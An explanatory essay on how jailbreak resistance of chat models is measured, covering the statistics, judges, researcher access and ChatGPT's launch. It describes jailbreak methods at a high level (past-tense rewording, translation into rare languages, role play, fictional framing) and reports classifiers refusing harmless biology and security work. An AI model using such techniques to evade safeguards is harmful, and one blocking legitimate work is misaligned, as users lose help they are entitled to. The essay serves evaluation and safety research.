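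*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, reported that jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models, so the old methods might well have been enough in 2025 to get help with stealing a car. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance across models, and the institute concluded that security depends mostly on how much work a company puts into it.

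The figures for 2026 do not show experts falling steadily behind. In February the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Decoder reported in May that the institute, testing GPT-5.5's protections against hacking, took six hours to find a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request. OpenAI then updated the protections, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The security vendor Penligent writes that the institute also found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours, and that OpenAI fixed the ones it knew about.

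The research group FAR.AI measured cost instead of time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) describes its attempts to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The group succeeded with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The cost of jailbreaking varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. These findings don't contradict the institute's results on GPT-5.6, because FAR.AI tested after OpenAI had made its fixes, and government experts may have put in more than $14,000 worth of effort.

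### Refusal figures from 2026

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with their models, sometimes include tests of a model without its filters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests run without the classifiers that protect the public service. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

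That comparison probably makes Astra look better than it is. OpenAI built the fixed jailbreak tests in the system card from prompts that attacking models had designed to beat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. But half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, and Astra also held up better against attackers who adjusted their approach over several turns. This suggests Astra learned more than how to refuse known attacks.

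A model that refuses 91.5% of these jailbreaks still does not refuse 8.5% of them, and an attacker can try more than one. These prompts were much harder to refuse than most, but the remaining failures explain why OpenAI also runs classifiers outside the model.

OpenAI reports that Astra is also less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or lecture the user. But before the release, OpenAI warned that the outer layers of safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security.

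Training the model can have the same drawback. In Anthropic's tests of hacking-related coding, its Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

Claude Fable 5 is the clearest example of a service that filters better. Anthropic released it in June alongside Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. When Fable 5's safeguards catch a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests.

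An average like that is of little use to a biologist. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the testing company Vals AI met refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of the long professional tasks in another test. By September, Anthropic had cut false alarms for Fable 5.1 to below the level of Fable 5 at launch and had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It still chose a wider safety margin than for Opus 5, because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, and accepted that the classifiers would still block some harmless work.

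## Why outside tests gave uncertain answers

Outside testers in ChatGPT's first year saw only the replies to their prompts. They could not tell from a reply which version of the model had produced it, whether a filter had intervened, or what the same prompt would produce on the next try. It was also hard to judge whether a reply counted as an answer. Any of these problems could make refusals look much firmer or much weaker than they were.

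### The model changed between tests

In December 2022, the blogger who re-tested the hotwiring prompts could only guess that OpenAI had patched one of them overnight. Such guesses were easier to check by mid-2023, because OpenAI offered developers March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) ran the same tasks on both versions of each model.

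One task used 100 sensitive questions that a chat model is not supposed to answer directly. The researchers labelled every reply by hand. They also put each question into the amoral-adviser prompt from Jailbreak Chat.

| Version | GPT-4, plain question | GPT-4, jailbreak | GPT-3.5, plain question | GPT-3.5, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 21% | 78% | 2% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 5% | 31% | 8% | 96% |

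In three months GPT-4 became much harder to jailbreak with this prompt, while GPT-3.5 hardly changed. The 78% figure, if published in May, would have been accurate for the March version of GPT-4 but far too high for the version that replaced it. On plain questions, GPT-4 gave fewer answers and GPT-3.5 gave more, though GPT-3.5's rise from 2 answers to 8 is small enough to be chance.

An update could also change refusals by accident. In another test, Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 not to write "sorry" or "as an AI model" when replying to the sensitive questions. The March version followed this instruction 74% of the time and the June version 19%. A ban on apologies was one of the two simple jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues had built, and a model that ignores the ban presumably resists that jailbreak better. Part of GPT-4's improvement may therefore have come from getting worse at following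 instructions. If so, a later update that fixed instruction-following could have undone that part of the improvement.

The researchers checked that random variation could not explain all the changes they saw. They asked each version of GPT-3.5 the same set of roughly 1,500 opinion questions twice. The March version's answers changed between runs on 2.8% of the questions and the June version's on 7.0%, but the two versions' answers differed from each other on 27%.

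Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4 in June, but they could not check whether that layer was part of the model or outside it.

### A refusal did not show where it came from

People had run into the same problem within days of ChatGPT's launch. In an online discussion in December 2022, one commenter looked at the traffic between the browser and OpenAI's servers and saw that ChatGPT always sent a request to a moderation service first. Another wondered why the moderation had then failed so often that week. In a different discussion, someone who had seen ChatGPT's system prompt asked where the content filters were, thinking OpenAI had written them in plain text.

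The traffic showed that a separate filter existed, but not what it did with each prompt. One commenter suggested working this out from which prompts it rejected or how long a request took. Another idea was to get ChatGPT to write something offensive only if a hidden text began with a certain letter, then see whether the filter reacted. Both ideas are clever, but people should not need them to find out which part of a product refused their request.

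Suppose one model refuses 60% of jailbreak attempts, and a filter blocks three quarters of the remaining answers. A second model refuses 90% and has no filter. Both services answer 10% of attempts, so they look equally safe to an outside tester. But if a developer builds an app on each model without a filter, the first app answers 40% of attempts and the second answers 10%.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists not knowing why a prompt had failed among the difficulties researchers described. A moderation service might have caught the prompt, the model might have declined, or the user interface might have cut off the reply. The same uncertainty applied to the undisclosed safeguard that appeared in GPT-3.5 in November 2023.

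Some public tests have since adopted this distinction. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026, introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index includes a test of whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques, and it considers blocks by a company's interface separately from refusals by the model.

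### How little six tries reveal

In December 2022, the blogger counted results for only one trick, a prompt injection, which failed once in six tries. That suggests a failure rate of about 17%, but with so few tries, the true rate could have been very different.

A standard way to find the limits is to ask which failure rates would make the result surprising. Call the true failure rate $f$ and assume that the tries are independent. At the lower limit, seeing even one failure in six has only a 2.5% chance:

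$$1-(1-f)^6=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad f\approx 0.4\%$$

At the upper limit, seeing no more than one failure has only a 2.5% chance:

$$(1-f)^6+6f(1-f)^5=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad f\approx 64\%$$

The 95% interval for the trick's failure rate runs from 0.4% to 64%, so it could fail anywhere from once in 240 tries to nearly two times in three. With ten failures in 60 tries, the same method gives about 8% to 29%, which is still wide but enough to rule out that the trick usually fails. A tester could have made 60 tries in an evening, but the interval would be valid only if OpenAI didn't update the model partway through.

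Screenshots were worse evidence than a test of six tries, because people chose which ones to share. Suppose 2,000 users try a wording that works 1% of the time. About 20 of them get an answer and post a screenshot, while the other 1,980 post nothing. Anyone who saw only those 20 screenshots would think the wording worked well. Selective reporting could also make a wording seem less effective than it was, since someone could announce after a single refusal that OpenAI had fixed a jailbreak.

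A single refusal is just as hard to interpret when researchers record everything. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, gave a small Llama-2 chat model 50 harmful requests without rewording them. When they made each request once, three different judges all found that the model answered none. They then asked for 100 replies to each request, using the default randomness setting of a popular program for running such models. The judge that assessed how useful replies were then counted 50% of the requests as answered, and an informal reading by hand gave about 42%.

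The number of tries can even change which jailbreak looks better. On another small model, Vicuna, researchers compared a nested science-fiction story with a method that keeps rephrasing the request. With one try per request, the story succeeded on 32% of requests. The rephrasing method, allowed five searches of up to five rounds each, succeeded on 64%. With five tries for the story and only one search for rephrasing, the story succeeded on 66% and rephrasing on 16%. The researchers changed both the number of replies and the number of searches for the rephrasing method, so they couldn't tell which mattered more. But a table that listed only 32% and 64% would have misled anyone choosing which weakness to fix first.

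### Judges counted different things

The past-tense experiment shows how much a success rate can depend on the judge. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used three judges. GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B assessed the content of each reply, while the third, a fixed rule, searched for common refusal phrases and counted a reply as a jailbreak if it found none.

| Model and request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 70B | Fixed rule |
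|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 1% | 1% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, past tense | 88% | 65% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini, direct | 1% | 1% | 34% |
| GPT-4o mini, past tense | 83% | 66% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, past tense | 53% | 25% | 61% |
| R2D2, direct | 23% | 21% | 34% |
| R2D2, past tense | 98% | 56% | 79% |

Before any rewording, GPT-4o mini answered a third of the harmful requests according to the fixed rule, but only one in a hundred according to GPT-4. Most of the replies that counted as answers only under the rule were presumably refusals in words that weren't on its list, or harmless replies that never refused outright. The measured effect of the past tense also depends on the judge. For GPT-4o mini, the past tense raised the share of requests answered by 82 percentage points according to GPT-4 and 46 according to the fixed rule.

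The ranking of the models also depends on the judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, R2D2 was the easiest model to jailbreak, but with Llama-3 70B, it resisted better than either version of GPT-4o. Putting requests in the past tense greatly increased the success rate for every model in the table under all three judges, so the main finding doesn't depend on which one is used. The results are less useful for determining which company's model refused most reliably.

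An even larger disagreement between scoring methods appeared in October 2026. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, tried them on three small open models, and translated the replies back into English. When any reply without a phrase from a list of refusals counted as a success, this jailbreak had a success rate of 96.0%, the best of the eight they tested. A judge that rated how specific and convincing the replies were gave it 2.7%, the worst of the eight. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 only translated the request into English. Those replies contained no apology, so the first method counted them as successes.

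The judges other than the phrase list also disagreed with each other. A classifier trained on human preferences gave the science-fiction story a success rate of zero, while the usefulness judge gave it 37.3%. Without reliable labels for each reply, the researchers could not say which was wrong.

Souly and colleagues had collected such labels in 2024 by paying five people to rate replies to 60 harmful requests put through 17 jailbreaks. They had 1,361 rated replies when their $2,500 budget ran out. Each reply's score was the median of its five ratings, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken). They compared automatic judges with these human scores. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, has two versions, one that gives a large model written instructions and one that uses a small model trained to judge replies.

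| Judge | Average error | Agreement with people on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, written instructions | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.02 | 0.90 |

A positive error means that the judge overstated how well jailbreaks worked. The last column is the correlation between the judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The refusal-phrase list scored below zero, so it tended to rank the less useful jailbreaks higher. OpenAI's filter instead understated how well jailbreaks worked, probably because many harmful replies fell outside the few categories it was built to flag.

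Most researchers in 2023 had no such comparison to guide them, and many judged responses with a phrase list or a quick question to another model. Agreeing on one judge helps, but *JailbreakEval* (2024), a toolkit for comparing judges, points out that a shared judge may still favour one kind of jailbreak over another, even though the comparison looks fair. A judge also doesn't keep its accuracy when someone replaces its underlying model. Nguyen and colleagues used StrongREJECT's instructions with a different model and acknowledged that the original accuracy checks no longer applied.

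### Answers that were no use

A judge can correctly find that a model did not refuse, even when its reply is useless to the user. An earlier paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic, and it showed the start of a reply that seemed to contain bomb-making instructions. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result and found that the complete replies were mostly vague or incoherent.

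Some of the questions were also bad tests. One collection of 520 harmful requests asked for bomb-making instructions 24 times. Two other collections included questions that a model could not answer, so no one could tell a good response from a bad one. One asked whether the user's symptoms meant cancer, without listing any symptoms, and the other asked for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a chat model should not have.

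StrongREJECT replaced these with 313 requests that major companies all prohibited and leading models refused. Each had an answer that a person with internet access could write within an hour, so the researchers knew roughly what a good one would contain. The judge scores a reply like this:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply to the hotwiring question that confidently describes connecting "the right wires" might get 0.7 for being convincing and 0.1 for being specific, which average to 0.4, while a phrase list would give the same reply a score of 1.

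Only two of the 37 jailbreaks had an average score above 0.5 on GPT-4o, and both used another language model to rewrite the request. But if an attacker tried every method on each request and kept the best reply, the average rose to 0.95. The low scores therefore suggest that most of the jailbreaks work poorly on their own, but they offer very little reassurance about a patient attacker who can recognise a good answer.

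The formula gives higher scores to answers that sound right. Fluent instructions with one wrong wire could score close to 1, and the judge might know no more about cars than the attacker does. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. The researchers made models treat harmless school mathematics or multiple-choice biology as forbidden, jailbroke the models, and marked their answers.

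Researchers got models to refuse in three ways. They used a system prompt to tell the model to refuse the subject, or fine-tuned it to do so. Outsiders couldn't fine-tune Claude 3.5 Haiku in this way, so the researchers rewrote arithmetic problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking until the model's own safety training made it refuse. To guard against the possibility that strange wording alone made the problems harder, they also rewrote them to be about unicorns and potions, and kept only those that Claude solved in that form.

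The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's original accuracy that disappears among the questions it does answer:

$$\text{tax}=\frac{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. When another language model kept rewriting the prompt until Llama answered, its accuracy fell by 91%, to about 8%. The largest drop in the study was 92%. On Claude, rewriting methods got past the refusal more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26%.

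Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. Filling the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions left most of Llama's accuracy intact, though on biology questions this jailbreak succeeded less than 20% of the time. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy, so the success rate alone was almost no guide to the quality of the answers.

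One of the researchers' examples shows how small the damage from a jailbreak can look. Claude correctly worked out a difference of 20 kilograms in a harmless problem about cargo. When the researchers changed the cargo to drugs, Claude refused. After a jailbreak, it explained its working in detail but made one mistake with the pay rises and arrived at 7. Someone who didn't already know the answer would probably have believed it.

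It's unclear how far these results apply to requests for real harm. A single mistake can make the answer to a sum wrong, but instructions can contain a mistake and still be mostly useful. Some of the largest losses in accuracy may also come from the rewriting itself, which can change a detail in the question. In some versions, the researchers told the rewriting model not to change the question, but a long story around a sum can still distract the model answering it.

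They also found that larger Llama models lost no less performance to jailbreaks than smaller ones. That pattern no longer holds, at least for Anthropic's models. The most capable Claude model that Zhu and colleagues tested in 2026 lost far less than the smallest.

### Who was allowed to look

Better statistics and better judges need many jailbreak attempts, and in 2023 those attempts usually broke the companies' terms of service. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed jailbreaks. A company could close a researcher's account without giving a reason or allowing an appeal. The group knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney, which suspended people most often. One artist investigating whether Midjourney copied films lost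 several accounts, and the cost quickly reached hundreds of dollars.

Researchers adapted in ways that affected what the public learned. Some showed their findings only to close contacts. Others picked milder problems, or waited to see what happened to whoever went first. Longpre and colleagues point out that these accounts come from informal conversations among people who had decided to do this work anyway, so they leave out anyone who was deterred entirely.

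In March 2024 the group proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments. A *legal safe harbor* would be a promise not to sue researchers who test a model in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. Companies could conceivably bring such lawsuits under American computer-crime and copyright laws. A *technical safe harbor* would protect these researchers' accounts from suspension. To provide it, a company could let universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers in advance, or offer a proper appeal after a suspension.

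One objection to protecting researchers is that anyone caught asking for bomb-making instructions would claim to be one. Longpre and colleagues answered that protection would depend on what the person did, including how they reported and published the flaw, and not on what they called themselves. Courts could examine that afterwards, and the company would not have the only say. This deals fairly well with lawsuits but less well with account suspensions, because a company has to decide whether to suspend someone before it knows what they will do with the model's answers. In June 2024, three of the group, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, took the case to American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*.

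OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though the group thought the scope of the protection was still ambiguous. Even with complete protection, researchers would still have been limited to typing prompts and reading replies.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that black-box access, which lets testers only send prompts and read the replies, is too little for a serious audit. Black-box tests can find failures but can't show that there are none. If a model refuses 300 harmful prompts in a row, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, and that figure applies only to similar prompts. If the tester didn't think to put requests in the past tense, the results don't show whether that rewording would get past the model's refusals.

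A company can also train a model to pass a particular test without making its refusals more reliable in general. An auditor who tested only past-tense requests would have passed the version of GPT-3.5 that had been trained to refuse them, regardless of how it handled other rewordings.

Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have two further kinds of access. *White-box* access lets auditors examine a model's weights and activations, and fine-tune it to see whether a harmful ability is still there. *Outside-the-box* access covers the training data, the documentation and the company's own test results. With outside-the-box access, Wei and colleagues could have checked whether GPT-4's refusal training included Base64 instead of having to infer it from the model's replies.

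Companies worry that giving outside auditors deeper access would leak their models. Researchers have proposed solutions such as letting auditors run experiments on the company's servers without copying the weights, or having auditors work at a secure site, as nuclear inspectors do at power plants. The researchers admit that nobody had yet built a remote system flexible and secure enough for every kind of test.

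*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box testing. Such testing works on any model regardless of how it is built, carries less risk than deeper access, and measures how the whole system, including its filters, behaves in practice. But a black-box result describes the system on the day of the test and could go out of date within months, as GPT-4's changes between March and June 2023 show.

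Models with published weights removed several of these obstacles. A researcher with a copy of Llama-2 could test the same version for years, turn off the randomness, leave out any filter and compare the chat model with its base model. The researcher also didn't need an account that a company could suspend. Longpre and colleagues noticed that outside research was concentrated on Llama and on OpenAI's models, which were less open but had far more users.

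By 2026 outside testers had somewhat better protection, but their access was very uneven. In January HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of permissions and legal protections that AI companies can adopt. CyberScoop compared it with the US Justice Department's decision four years earlier to stop seeking criminal charges against good-faith security researchers. The framework covers AI safety research as well as ordinary security research, but it protects researchers only if a company adopts it.

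On its security page in 2026, OpenAI welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" and offers rewards for reports of "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws". That wording alone does not make clear whether a chat model has a security flaw if it explains how to hotwire a car to anyone who asks in verse.

Government testers get more access than most, but even the UK AI Security Institute could not check the final version of GPT-5.5's protections. Ordinary researchers depend on the public service, and in June 2026 some of them lost access to it. Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*, reported that the Trump administration had effectively barred anyone who was not a US national from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to an October 2026 Lawfare article on the government's new licensing powers, both models came back on 1 July. For nearly three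 weeks, researchers who were not US nationals could not test Fable 5's refusals themselves and had to rely on Anthropic's account.

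## What the developers knew and whether the failures mattered

Users got past ChatGPT's refusals within a day of its release, and people began arguing almost at once about whether OpenAI had expected this. If the company had knowingly released a model with weak safeguards, others could judge that decision on its merits. But if the failures surprised OpenAI, it might misjudge its safeguards again with a more dangerous model.

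### The argument over surprise

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, thought the failures had surprised OpenAI. In his view, the company believed it was trying hard at precautions but had nobody on its team who was "really creative about breaking stuff". Many people on the internet were, and they got past ChatGPT's safeguards within a day.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's collection of jailbreaks said that the idea that OpenAI thought there were none reflected a poor understanding of how AI companies work. OpenAI had warned in its launch post that ChatGPT would sometimes respond to harmful instructions, and the commenter took this to refer to jailbreaks. Because the attacks were easy to find, the commenter thought it unlikely that OpenAI had written the warning without seeing any examples, or had seen some and assumed that Twitter users would never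 find any. The commenter accepted that users had probably found funnier and more reliable jailbreaks than OpenAI had.

The commenter also took the risks of AI seriously, and worried that a wrong accusation would make the companies discount Yudkowsky's other warnings.

Yudkowsky also based his view on ChatGPT's frequent denials of abilities that it turned out to have when users asked differently. He assumed that OpenAI had trained it to make these denials and that the company believed they were mostly true. The commenter thought the model was more likely generalizing from a few demonstrations, such as one in which the assistant explained that it couldn't browse the internet. Another user pointed out that about 80% of the time, ChatGPT denied being able to generate random numbers, which OpenAI had surely not trained it to do.

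Yudkowsky came to accept that OpenAI had not trained these replies in detail. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, later gave a similar account in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023). He said nobody had explicitly put in ChatGPT's stock phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", which emerged in training because human raters ranked it highly.

That left the speed of the jailbreaks as the main evidence of surprise, and it is weak evidence. Let $S$ mean that OpenAI was surprised, $K$ that it knew, and $J$ that users jailbroke the model within a day. Then

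$$\frac{P(S\mid J)}{P(K\mid J)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(K)}\times\frac{P(J\mid S)}{P(J\mid K)}$$

Suppose that, before any jailbreaks appeared, OpenAI was equally likely to have overlooked the problem or to have known about it and released the model anyway. Suppose also that quick jailbreaks had a 95% chance of happening in the first case and a 90% chance in the second. Seeing them then raises the probability that OpenAI overlooked the problem from 50% to about 51%. These numbers are invented, but the change is small because the two chances are close. A company that knows its refusals are weak, and can't fix them, will release a model that is about as easy to jailbreak as one whose weaknesses went unnoticed.

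The same dispute came up under another post, *OpenAI’s Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, which said the launch seemed not to have gone as OpenAI expected. When challenged on this, its author quoted Yudkowsky. A reader replied that the jailbreaks had done no known damage and had given OpenAI data for fixing the holes, which might have been the plan all along. ChatGPT coloured some questions red as illegitimate but still answered them, next to a button for sending feedback. The author conceded that the quick jailbreaks were only weak evidence that OpenAI was surprised, but complained that the company had promised to be open about how well its methods worked and had left outsiders to speculate.

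### How OpenAI could have proved it

Yudkowsky thought OpenAI could have avoided the argument by announcing at launch that it knew of reliable ways around its safety training, expected users to find some immediately, and planned to keep ChatGPT running. To be more convincing, it could also have published hashes of its four best attacks and revealed the text once Twitter users had found them.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. No known practical method can recover the text from its hash.

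Before the launch, OpenAI would write down that ChatGPT explains how to hotwire a car when the user asks for a film scene. It would add a long random number to that sentence and publish a hash of the two together. Without the random number, outsiders could hash thousands of likely sentences until one matched. Once users had found the trick, OpenAI would publish the sentence and the number, and anyone could check that they produced the hash it had published before the launch.

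To cheat, OpenAI would have to prepare two texts with the same hash, one for each outcome. With a good 256-bit hash this takes around $2^{128}$ attempts, or about ten billion billion years at a trillion attempts per second.

A match would prove that somebody at OpenAI had written down the weakness in time. It wouldn't prove that managers knew about it or that anyone had tried to fix it. It also wouldn't show how often OpenAI thought the trick worked, unless the text included an estimate. A vague text would prove very little, since a prediction that users might get round refusals with fiction would match many jailbreaks. A company could publish 500 hashes and reveal only the four texts that made it look good, so it would have to commit to revealing them all, even though some might describe jailbreaks that still worked.

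Yudkowsky also suggested an easier option, which was for staff to write down their predictions inside the company, in enough detail that far fewer jailbreaks would have counted as a pleasant surprise. He expected that otherwise many of them would convince themselves afterwards that they had predicted what happened.

### What Anthropic's testers had missed

A study Anthropic published earlier in 2022 gave outsiders some idea of what a developer could find before release. In it, 324 crowd workers tried to get harmful replies out of models much like ChatGPT, including some trained with RLHF to act as helpful assistants. The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew larger, but the other types showed no such trend.

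Anthropic's researchers also tested the models informally and found kinds of attack that worked but were missing from the crowd workers' data. One was role play. The RLHF model complied when they asked it to enter "4chan mode", named after a forum notorious for offensive posts.

Two readers of the study drew opposite lessons from this. The first looked through the crowd workers' attempts and found even the most successful ones against the best RLHF model rather boring, and nothing like what users had got out of ChatGPT. This reader argued that the crowd workers must have missed a lot, unless Anthropic was much better than OpenAI at making harmless assistants, and that an open release would have exposed the role-play weakness within 24 hours, for free. The reader took the study as some evidence that internal testing is not enough.

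The commenter who had argued that OpenAI knew about the failures in advance thought the same passage proved the opposite. Anthropic's staff had found role-play attacks without a large project, so the commenter concluded that internal testing could find attacks of this kind, and that the hard part was building a model that resisted them. The commenter still considered outside testing useful for learning how bad the worst attacks were.

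Both can be right, because a few testers can establish that jailbreaks exist without finding most of them. If a particular trick occurs to one person in 10,000, the chance that at least one of 324 people thinks of it is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{324}\approx 3\%$$

A trick that occurs to one person in 10,000 would occur to about 100 of a million users, but probably to none of 324 crowd workers. But the difference in numbers doesn't explain why the crowd workers' data lacked role play, which occurred to many ChatGPT users on the first day. If a trick occurs to one person in 100, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 324 workers would think of it. The crowd workers may have had less time or less reason to experiment than people who wanted to show off their results on Twitter.

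Finding this weakness early may be why Anthropic's Claude v1.3 resisted role play so well by spring 2023.

### What OpenAI's staff said later

In March 2023 Leike told Heaven that "it’s not like we didn’t know that jailbreaking was possible before the release". Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, agreed that the company had not completely missed the problem and was not very surprised by it. Yudkowsky had warned about this kind of hindsight, and both speakers had an obvious interest in not looking careless. But OpenAI had written its warning about harmful instructions before any user had tried the model. Together, the warning and the later statements make it very likely that OpenAI knew before the release that ChatGPT could be jailbroken.

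It is less clear how easily OpenAI expected users to get past ChatGPT's refusals. Agarwal said in the interview that users had to try "convoluted methods" to get something bad out of ChatGPT, but also that it was quite easy to write prompts that stopped it refusing.

Because ChatGPT used the same techniques as earlier models, the OpenAI team did nothing different to prepare it for release. According to Leike, everybody at OpenAI tried to break it, as did outside groups, and trusted users had early access. This testing turned up unwanted replies, but Agarwal said GPT-3.5, which was already available, produced all the same kinds. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said the biggest worry was that the model made up facts. In the company's "limited evaluations", ChatGPT seemed somewhat more factual and safer than other models.

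The number of people who used it did surprise them. A press account quoted by Willison (2023) describes a betting pool on how many users it would have in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, which was too low by at least a factor of ten. Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't realise it had launched. This is slightly at odds with Leike's "everybody", although people could have tested the model without knowing its release date.

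The comparison with GPT-3.5 left out the difference in access. ChatGPT may have given the same kinds of bad replies, but anyone could type into it, while developers had reached GPT-3.5 through a programming interface. As a result, far more people were looking for jailbreaks and could use ones that others had found.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 were more extensive. The Financial Times (2023) interviewed more than a dozen members of the red team, which included academics, teachers, lawyers, risk analysts and security researchers. Each had spent between 10 and 40 hours testing the model over several months, and OpenAI used their findings to retrain it before the wider launch. According to the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI also used data from people's use of earlier models to make GPT-4 harder to trick. The card's example of what GPT-4 had learned to refuse was "direct requests for illicit advice", which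 does not cover indirect requests such as asking for a film scene about hotwiring a car.

GPT-4 is a useful check on Yudkowsky's inference because OpenAI knew about jailbreaks by March 2023. It had tested for them and trained the model against them, but the GPT-4 it released was still easy to jailbreak. Wei and colleagues jailbroke it on the same requests OpenAI had used to evaluate it.

### How much harm a jailbreak could do

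The commenter who defended OpenAI also thought it had been right to release ChatGPT, even if its refusals were ineffective. The commenter argued that anyone could find instructions for hotwiring a car with Google, so a user who had to work around a refusal to get them as a poem had gained nothing, not even convenience. In the commenter's view, OpenAI probably wanted most to avoid bad publicity and nudging ordinary users in bad directions, and refusals that failed only when users deliberately worked around them mostly dealt with both. Another reader compared the screenshots to typing hate speech into Microsoft Word and then blaming Microsoft.

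The commenter saw some value in failing publicly, because it gave other researchers a clear target to beat. OpenAI probably also told itself that it could learn from users' attacks. The commenter thought this was partly true, but suspected that the company exaggerated it to justify releasing products faster. The larger harms of the launch were hype and faster progress towards dangerous AI, and jailbreaks had little to do with either.

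This is a good argument about car theft, but it covers only harms that come from information. Lawfare argued that ChatGPT's weaknesses mattered because some people find the mass production of hate speech "fun and profitable", and a search engine doesn't write new hate speech on demand. In 2019, OpenAI itself had at first refused to release GPT-2, a much weaker text generator.

The argument also depends on what a model can do. The reader who made the comparison with Word said the case would be different if a model could give better instructions than a Google search or write superhumanly persuasive political text. In 2026 the leading companies put their strongest defences around weapons and hacking, where they no longer assume that a search engine would be just as useful.

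Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky were also worried less about cars than about the training method. Mowshowitz's post was about the "full futility" of trying to control a model by tuning its output. On this view, the harmless subject made ChatGPT a low-stakes test of a method that companies might later rely on to control dangerous abilities, and the method had failed. Someone asked in reply what exactly it was futile for. One screenshot is enough to show failure if the goal is that a model never gives a harmful answer, but refusal training had partly worked even in 2022 if the goal is to make casual misuse more trouble than it's worth.

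Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, made the case that a partial success would not be good enough later on. Alexander compared ChatGPT with an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety group that had tried to train a story-writing model never to include violence. Redwood had to find and punish about 6,000 bad outputs to halve the rate at which they occurred. If each further 6,000 halved it again, which Alexander offered only as a guess, then after $n$ examples the failure rate would be

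$$f(n)=f_0\,2^{-n/6000}$$

where $f_0$ is the rate at the start. A model that began by failing on one attempt in ten would, after 60,000 examples, fail on about one in 10,000. That would be a great improvement, but a million attempts would still produce about 100 failures.

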